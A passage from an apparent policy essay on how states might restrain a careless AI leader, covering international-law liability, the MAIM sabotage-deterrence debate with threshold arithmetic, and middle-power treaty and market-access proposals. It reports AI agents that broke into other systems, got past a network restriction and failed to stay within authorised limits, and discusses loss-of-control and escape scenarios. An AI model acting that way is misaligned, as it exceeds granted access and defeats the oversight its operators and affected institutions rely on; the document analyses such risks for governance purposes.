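International law can hold a state responsible for carelessness, a category that Walt's theory lacks. But an American company's act does not automatically count as an act of the United States. The rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001 attribute a company's conduct to a state in only a few situations, such as when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the act as its own.

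The test of control is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, although it had armed, trained and paid them. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations. Nothing suggests that the US government directed the OpenAI agent that was looking up spending on skin creams. The answer might be different if the government directed a company to train a dangerous system for government use.

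A state can still be responsible for failing to control a private company. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. A privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931, and the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". This became known as the no-harm rule. The tribunal also ordered the smelter to monitor its emissions and limit them according to the weather.

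Courts now treat the rule mainly as a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. These may include passing and enforcing laws and requiring a risk study before a project begins. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take. If it does all this and an accident happens anyway, it has not broken the rule.

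A government that wanted to bring a claim against the United States over an AI accident would have to show four things:

1. The duty applies to this kind of harm. The International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities cover harm through "physical consequences", which may exclude the copying of files. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop harm it knows about, while Britain doubts that there is a binding rule.

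2. The harm, or the risk of it, was serious. The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disaster, which would matter a great deal for superintelligence.

3. The United States knew of the danger or should have known. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that killed 44 British sailors in the Corfu Channel, because nobody could have laid them there without Albania noticing.

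4. The United States failed to take steps that a reasonable government would have taken, and these would probably have prevented the harm.

The Medicare breach would fail at least two of these tests. It did little damage, and in June even OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A claim over a similar accident in 2027 would be stronger on the third test, because American officials have now read disclosures of many such incidents and would find it harder to plead ignorance.

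A country with a good claim against the United States would still need a court to hear it, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it. Other countries could ask the United Nations General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu and its supporters did over climate change. In 2025 the court answered that states must use due diligence to prevent serious harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. A similar opinion on AI would not bind the United States, but unlike compensation, it could come before an accident.

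### Whether American practice is reckless

President Trump has given his critics some of their best evidence. Axios reported that by mid-September 2026 he had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, under which the companies are to adopt internal controls, set up a board committee and hire an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

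The companies have not always been careful either. OpenAI gave its Medicare agent access to the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products. This looks like negligence, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were breaking into other people's systems. It knew by 20 September, when an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February. According to Semafor, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

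But the companies found most of these incidents themselves and made them public. They have also delayed their own work, which a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of that month. After the September incident it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training them only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

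Parts of American government other than the president also oversee AI companies. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws have gaps. For example, California's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

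The absence of deaths or a national catastrophe so far, which defenders of American practice can also cite, is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If there were a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, the world would still have had a 95% chance of getting through 2026 without one. The small breaches do not show that a catastrophe is likely either, because an agent that breaks into a website to answer a question about skin medicines is still far from superintelligent.

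The charge of recklessness is stronger against the federal government than against the companies. The companies have stopped some of their work after learning of a danger, while the president has refused to make them do so. Whether his refusal is reckless depends partly on what he believes. If he sincerely thinks the warnings are exaggerated, he may be only negligent, or he may be right. Other governments bear the same risk whatever he believes, and they all currently depend on competing companies to stay cautious voluntarily.

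### How much the Australian case reveals

Australia saw a danger, but mostly a modest one. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the review concentrated on cyber security and on who should notify whom. Walt's theory would not predict an alliance against the United States over such a danger. The case shows how an ally responded to a small accident and a slow apology, but Australia might respond differently to a danger that threatened its survival.

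The Medicare breach also provides only half of the comparison between allies and rivals, since no rival of the United States was the victim. Australia's own record provides part of the other half. Australia relied on its alliances and defences in responding to Chinese hacking, but mainly on rules in responding to OpenAI. It also wanted common international standards for reporting AI incidents. This response, like the one to Chernobyl, fits Wallander and Keohane's account of risks. Moving the Medicare statistics to a better-protected government site was a more self-reliant measure, and it will make intrusion harder whatever the motive.

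Australia risked little by complaining about OpenAI, which had already admitted the breach and supported a duty to report. Criticising American policy would have been riskier, because Australia relies on the United States for its defence, hopes to attract AI data centres, and had already drawn criticism from Washington by banning social media for children under 16. Albanese reportedly complained to Altman. Given these risks, Albanese's silence about the White House reveals little about what he thought of it.

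OpenAI did change its conduct, replacing live internet access with stored copies of web pages in the training environments involved and expanding its monitoring. Australian pressure probably helped speed up notification, since the company took 30 days to report the Medicare breach but 48 hours to report the later one in New South Wales. The pauses in training are harder to credit to Australia. The first began before the Australian government knew that anything had happened, and the breach of 20 September gave OpenAI its own reason for the second.

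## The proposal to deter a dangerous AI project by sabotage

Australia could rely on rules because OpenAI admitted the breach and supported a duty to report the next one. A government that believed it was about to win a race to superintelligence might refuse inspections, leaving other states to live with the danger or try to stop the project themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who went on to lead AI development at Meta. They think rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to bring disaster or domination, and that the prospect of this could deter states from starting one. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

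MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by the researcher Oscar Delaney, likewise presents their argument as a forecast that countries will use force. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack so they don't have to resort to missiles.

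### How the standoff would work

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. People could not check every step without slowing the process down, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a loss of control is highly likely at full speed. A state that kept control might get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

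Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if these failed, and physically attack data centres only after that. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want states to make this order of escalation known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can expect sabotage without knowing who would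 carry it out. That is true, but a state that does not know who sabotaged it may also retaliate against the wrong country.

The standoff would last only as long as AI projects stayed vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies and hackers could still get in. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also suggest that states build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a harmless chatbot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and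 sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last forever. They hope states will eventually agree to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and to share the benefits.

### Accident and domination

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a rival's project might threaten a state's survival. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else.

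Only the loss of control is a threat without hostile intent, because an escaped AI system can do damage without any further decision by a government. Domination requires a government to choose to use its power against others. That government may be friendly while its companies are building the AI, so a worried rival has to guess what it will want later. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The rival's guess is still a judgement about intentions, which Walt's theory already covers.

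MAIM's definition concerns a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", so it fits domination better than accident. A careless ally may not be making such a bid. Elsewhere, however, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk, which would cover a state that created such a risk without meaning harm. They prescribe MAIM both for superweapons and for a recursion that gets out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state's allies would have good reason to be gravely worried if it began a recursion.

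The historical precedents for preventive attack mostly concern hostile intent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and American officials who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, they feared what a hostile government would do with its power. Western governments wanted the reactors at Kozloduy closed, but nobody bombed them. Comparing reactors with data centres is a little unfair, because bombing a reactor could release the radiation the attacker fears, while destroying a data centre would not release an AI system that was still inside.

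One well-known proposal to use force rests on the fear of an accident. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Its members would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so whether the data centre's owners are friendly makes little difference to him.

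### How frightened a state would have to be

A simple rule shows when a strike might look worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project ends in a loss of control, *C* the cost of that to the state considering a strike, and *r* the share of the risk that the strike would remove. Let *w* be the chance that the strike starts a war, and *W* the cost of the war. The strike looks worthwhile if

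*p* × *C* × *r* > *w* × *W*

Suppose that a war would be 30% as bad as losing control of AI, and that a strike would remove 30% of the risk of losing control but have a 20% chance of starting a war. If *p* is the probability of losing control without a strike, the strike would be worthwhile if *p* × 0.3 were greater than 0.2 × 0.3. The state would therefore have to believe that *p* was above 20%.

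These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. Covert sabotage that removed 10% of the risk and had a 2% chance of starting a war would be worthwhile if the risk were above 6%. A missile strike that removed half the risk and had a 50% chance of starting a war would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 30%. If the war would be nuclear and 90% as bad as losing control, the threshold in the original example would rise from 20% to 60%. If the strike removed only 5% of the risk, with the other original numbers unchanged, no level of risk would justify it.

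A 20% threshold would allow very reckless projects. The imaginary government with 340 million citizens, which was willing to accept a 1.5% risk of killing everyone, would not be attacked. A strike on its project would be worthwhile only if the chance of starting a war were below 1.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for AI risk to stay near three in a million, the highest risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. A project could carry several thousand times that risk and still not be worth attacking under the rule.

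Fear of domination lowers the threshold. Let *m* be the chance that the rival, if it keeps control of its AI, uses it to dominate the state considering a strike, and let *D* be the cost of that. The rival can dominate only if it has not lost control, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. If a strike reduces both dangers by the same share, it looks worthwhile when

*r* × [*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *D*] > *w* × *W*

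The table keeps the original numbers and assumes that domination would be half as bad as a loss of control.

| Chance of domination if the rival keeps control | Risk of losing control above which a strike looks worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 0% |

An ally that fully trusts the leader belongs in the top row. A rival in the bottom row would attack if it saw any risk of an accident, and a rival that thought domination even more likely would attack a project it considered perfectly safe. The ally and the rival could therefore agree exactly on how careless the leader was but disagree about whether to attack.

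### Whether fear of an accident would be enough

If governments agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that a full-speed recursion would probably end in a loss of control, they would be well past the 20% threshold even if they did not fear domination. But they would still have to be sure that a strike would remove much of the risk, which depends on who is second in the AI race.

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so they question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A narrow gap also creates a problem for a state that fears accidents. If it destroys the leader's project and the runner-up tries the same thing six months later, it has delayed the danger by only six months. The attacker may itself be the runner-up, in which case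 it has to stop its own project too, or the sabotage only shifts the danger from the leader's project to its own.

A state frightened enough to risk war over a rival's project should also find halting its own attractive, since that carries no risk of war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the choice between developing superintelligence and halting, and finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. This is more likely the worse the state thinks losing control would be. The paper replies to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

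Hendrycks and colleagues are also sceptical of moratoriums. They argue that each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and that no treaty would hold without verification and the threat of force. This suggests that sabotage on grounds of safety alone would be more promising as a way for states that have halted their own projects to stop others from going ahead. Yudkowsky's proposal would work this way, and would apply even to countries outside the agreement. An attacker that had stopped its own project would be much easier to believe when it said it feared an accident.

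Rivals might also sabotage a safe project by mistake. If any one rival can disable a project, the most frightened rival decides whether it continues. If five states could do this, and each independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a safe project and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack would be about 41%. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the outcome depends on the most pessimistic saboteur rather than the most optimistic developer.

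### Red lines and visibility

For deterrence to work, the leader has to know what will provoke an attack, and several critics complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has at least one, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify sabotage. Abecassis objects that this process might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would last months or years, and that inspections would let states draw earlier lines if the process turned out to be faster.

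The line may also be hard to see because developers approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI is arguably already in the early stages of improving itself, since AI engineering now depends so much on AI coding agents. A company could hand a little more of its research to AI every month without any step that looked like a decision to begin self-improvement.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that some vagueness helps. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. But courts can decide what was reasonable after the event, while a state accused of dangerous AI research would learn that it had gone too far only when it was attacked. The nuclear example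 also suggests that sabotaging a large data centre or its power supply may be riskier than it looks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer Jason Ross Arnold, who worries that rivals could not see AI progress well enough and that a sudden advance might surprise them. They accept that this raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it would do so in a race without MAIM too. They would use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, reasoning that a state will open its data centres if rivals might otherwise assume the worst.

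Poor visibility is a particular problem for a state that fears only accidents. The size of a rival's data centres and the number of its chips give some indication of how capable its AI is, which is what a state that fears domination needs to know. But a state that fears an accident needs to know how well the developers control the AI, and satellite images don't show that. OpenAI took 53 days to notice that its own agent had broken into Medicare's files, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have done worse.

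### Nuclear-armed targets and sceptical leaders

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a programme, and it is hard to imagine either government risking nuclear war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute, have also questioned whether a preventive attack is likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) surveys these views and puts Burdette's work at the low end of the range and Hendrycks's at the high end.

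Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments are more alert than this. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI laboratories, and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts do too. Attitudes can also change quickly, since most people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. States are therefore likely to have plans for sabotage, but a state could have such a plan and still be unwilling to use it against a nuclear power.

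Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. But that state would be acting to avoid domination. For a state worried only about accidents, the same evidence might come too late to be useful, because a system already in a rapid takeoff might escape before anybody agreed on what to do.

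Disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely, because a government that regards it as science fiction will not attack anyone to prevent it. But such a government also will not ask developers to build it carefully, so an accident becomes more likely.

### Whether the threat makes racing less attractive

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops work or suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

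*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other does. The paper cautions that only the order of these numbers matters, so using their sizes here is only an illustration. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves a lone racer with 3, the same as if nobody had raced. It then loses nothing by trying, because it gets 4 if the sabotage fails and 3 if it succeeds. If wasted effort means that sabotage leaves it with 2 instead, racing gives it less on average than the 3 it would get if nobody raced, once the sabotage has a better than even chance of success.

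A sabotaged project could waste substantial effort, since frontier AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They also say that MAIM can be useful without deterring every project. The fear of accidents supports this point, because a disabled project cannot escape anyone's control, even if its owner is undeterred.

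In "The Manhattan Trap" (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the danger of attack to argue against racing to superintelligence at all, calling such a race self-defeating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that nations that believe advanced AI would bring a decisive advantage have a reason to go to war to keep it from their adversaries. The larger the expected advantage, the stronger the reason to attack whoever is about to gain it. A leading state that announces its intention to dominate AI therefore gives its rivals a motive to attack that carelessness alone might not.

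Hendrycks and Khoja agree that building superintelligence invites conflict, but say critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would make attacks less chaotic. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the bid for domination better, and that sabotage can be self-defence.

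The reply is persuasive for a leader that is trying to dominate. It is less persuasive for one that is only careless, because the threat may make that leader more careless. Sabotage could lead its companies to hide their work or rush to finish before the next attack. Suppose the threat caused a leader to rush and raised the risk of losing control from 20% to 30%. A strike that reduced this higher risk by three-tenths would leave it at 21%, slightly above the original 20%. Other states might do better to offer the leader something for slowing down, or to penalize its risk-taking economically.

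### What a leader could do to reassure others

A leading state that wanted to avoid attack could also try to look less threatening. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might demonstrate restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made this easy. They worry that its adversaries might believe AI could give it such power, though they are not sure that it could do so for any country. They do not claim that demonstrating restraint is the best way to avoid a preventive war.

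The obvious method is a public promise. Breaking it would damage America's reputation, which gives the government some reason to keep it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated the world would no longer need to care much about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge change, or the same people change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

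Spending money to show good faith does not help much either. An aggressive government would pay too, since it would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals quiet until its AI was ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest admit that an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, and that any deposit it would agree to now might seem trivial once AI had made it rich.

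The most ambitious idea is to build AI that cannot or will not help to attack other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, and rivals would need to verify both that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Useful research might also lead to weapons indirectly. Patell and Guest aim most of their measures at the government, although private companies are developing the AI. One reason they give is that America's adversaries may believe the government and the companies are closely linked, whether or not they are. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

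These measures do not have to be perfect. Adversaries are unsure whether AI will make domination possible and whether the United States would want it, so a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. In the table of thresholds, if a promise lowered a rival's estimate of the chance of domination from 40% to 20%, the accident risk above which a strike looked worthwhile would rise from zero to 11%.

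However, a promise about the leader's aims does not reassure an ally in the top row, which already thinks the chance of domination is zero. The ally worries that the leader will lose control by mistake, and nobody can promise not to make mistakes. Even a rival that came to trust the leader's intentions completely would have a reason to attack if it thought the risk of an accident was above 20%.

Some measures could even make AI less safe. To guarantee that no future American AI would ever help conquer another country, developers would have to ensure that each system passed the guarantee on to the systems it helped design, and that nobody could remove it. Patell and Guest point out that people often regard the ability to change an AI's goals as essential for preventing accidents. A rule against conquest that nobody could alter might reassure China but prevent engineers from correcting some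 other fault.

Conversely, safety measures that made the leader's AI perfectly controllable would satisfy its allies but not a rival that feared domination. In the model used for the table, a rival that puts the chance of domination at 50% will attack no matter how safe the project becomes.

A few measures would help with both fears. Inspectors who could check what an AI system could do, and whether it obeyed its developers, would be useful to both a nervous ally and a suspicious rival. Chips in a foreign country could be a safeguard as well as a deposit if the host was allowed to cut the power when something went wrong, although this would not help once the system had copied itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together. The leading state would have to trust the others not to switch off its AI just because that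 state was ahead.

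## Proposals for weaker states to restrain the leader together

Most countries have no frontier AI project of their own, and very few could risk sabotaging one in a nuclear-armed state. They do have customers, factories and power stations that AI companies need. Several writers have proposed that middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China, use these together to restrain whoever is leading. (Scholars disagree about which states count, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out.)

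### A treaty without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, proposes a binding treaty to stop anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. The treaty would not need American or Chinese cooperation at the start. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Amadori and colleagues suggest borrowing MIRI's inspection rules and focus on how to pressure other countries into accepting them.

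The alternative is called the "Vassal's Wager". A country that cannot compete in AI allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. In Walt's terms, this is bandwagoning. The country is also betting that the superpower will keep control of its AI, something the weaker country has little or no say in.

Amadori and colleagues propose a treaty that would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population, but they do not say which countries should join. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The precedents cited for the treaty include the Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

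Penalties would rise as a country's AI research became more dangerous:

1. Stronger export controls
2. Sanctions on particular targets
3. Broad embargoes
4. Complete economic isolation

The treaty would set out in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one, and all members would impose the penalties at the same time. A state outside the treaty would therefore know what to expect and could not easily retaliate against one member alone. Because the penalties apply to the research itself, they could influence a government that does not expect a disaster.

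In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against armed attack, but it is doubtful that members could extend this right to cover research by a country that never signed the treaty. Under the clause, governments would treat carelessness like an invasion, which Walt's theory gives them little reason to do.

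Amadori and colleagues' case for such drastic measures depends on the strong assumptions that whoever fully automates AI research will gain a lead that can only grow, and that a superpower might lose control of the result. Their earlier paper, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls these the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines. It also describes a "replacement" doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over a lot of human work without conquering or killing anyone. A government that holds the replacement view would have no reason to risk an embargo for this treaty.

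Their other big assumption is that countries will adopt the treaty early, when diplomatic and economic pressure may be enough. Amadori and colleagues concede that once a superpower believes total victory is close, even complete isolation may not stop it. They hope that long before then, each superpower will see that it could badly weaken the other by joining the treaty, and that the race will turn into cooperation.

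### Testing as the price of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a milder proposal in a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarised in October. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union open their combined markets only to companies that test their systems for safety before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on red lines in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

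This approach is much closer to managing a risk than resisting a threat, because the leader's companies stay in the market and help run the safety system. It would also be easier to start. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes national rules that could converge on testing, incident reporting and protecting advanced models from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic already support mandatory reporting.

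Such rules would not cover accidents in training or testing, like the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches. To cover those, the coalition could require audits of the whole company, including its unreleased systems. A company that stood to lose a quarter of its sales might agree to the audits, unless it thought its next system would make those sales unimportant.

### Independence instead of restraint

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a real choice over the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says many countries now have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese ones that anyone can download. Ian Bremmer (2026), who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, warns that the two superpowers will lock in deals with developing countries one at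 a time, after which other governments will find it much harder to restrain either superpower.

Pooling computing power and researchers would make middle powers less vulnerable to American pressure, so it might help them restrain the leader later. But it would not make the leader more careful, and if the pooled project became a serious competitor, it could even make the race more dangerous.

### What a coalition could withhold

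The countries LaForge and Orr name together produce more of the world's output than the United States, which produces about 26%. They would pass both of the treaty's 20% tests, but only with India.

| Group | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union alone | 18% | 5% |
| LaForge and Orr's countries | 29% | 29% |
| The same without India | 26% | 11% |

*Calculated from International Monetary Fund estimates of output at market exchange rates in 2025*

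Rich democracies cannot do this by themselves. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, counts 844 million people in one possible group of fourteen larger rich democracies, about 10% of the world's population. Even if Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico joined the countries in the bottom row, the share would reach only about 19%. India would therefore have a near-veto over an early start.

The EU's proposed digital tax gives a rough idea of what the EU market is worth to large technology companies. The Greek news site Flash.gr (2026), citing Politico, reports that a 3% tax on revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and users' data would raise €5.2 billion a year, which implies about €173 billion in taxed revenue. Most of that revenue has little to do with frontier AI, but Google and Meta, which would have to pay the tax, are also leading AI developers.

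Chip-making gives a few middle powers more specific leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for this process. Two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading chips.

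However, an embargo on machines works slowly and would leave the United States with the chips it already has. ASML also makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production too. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on American military protection, so the countries with the most control over supplies have some of the strongest reasons not to use it. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes such control as the dominant strategy of middle powers that want AI of their own. Dylan has interviewed former American and Dutch officials to find out whether it produces leverage.

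The main precedent is discouraging. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. CoCom had these problems even with the leading economy as a member, an advantage that a coalition of weaker states would lack.

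Middle powers have less to withhold in computing power and data-centre sites. In a 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which covered only part of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance, China 15% and everyone else roughly 10%. Middle powers could refuse land and electricity to new American data centres, but Donald Trump already wants them built in the United States. UA.News' *Trump threatened to impose massive fines on companies that build data centers* reports that he promised "huge fines" for American companies that build them abroad.

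### How the United States could hit back

The American government has repeatedly threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. These disputes were about money and competition rather than AI safety, but they are the best available guide to how the government might respond to a rule that kept untested American AI out of foreign markets.

- In December 2025, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services. It named several companies, including the software maker SAP and the French AI developer Mistral.
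- In April 2026 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that he had trade actions in draft and wanted "outcomes" from the EU, Australia and South Korea. The Korea Times (2026) reports that he gave France as an example, because it had held off on raising its digital tax to 6%.
- In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a narrower threat, against EU countries planning new ones.
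- In July he promised new tariffs on the EU over a $1 billion fine on Google, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026).
- In November the State Department told Politico that it opposed an EU-wide digital tax. The day before EU leaders met to discuss their budget, news emerged that Washington had proposed tariffs of up to 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners over excess industrial capacity, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026).

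The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so a 100% tariff would endanger roughly a hundred times as much trade as the digital tax would raise in revenue. Washington also rewards countries that settle separately. LB.ua reports that Washington plans to apply lower rates in November to partners that have trade deals or reach them later. South Korea promised in its own deal not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policy, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank that wants Washington to do more against foreign digital rules.

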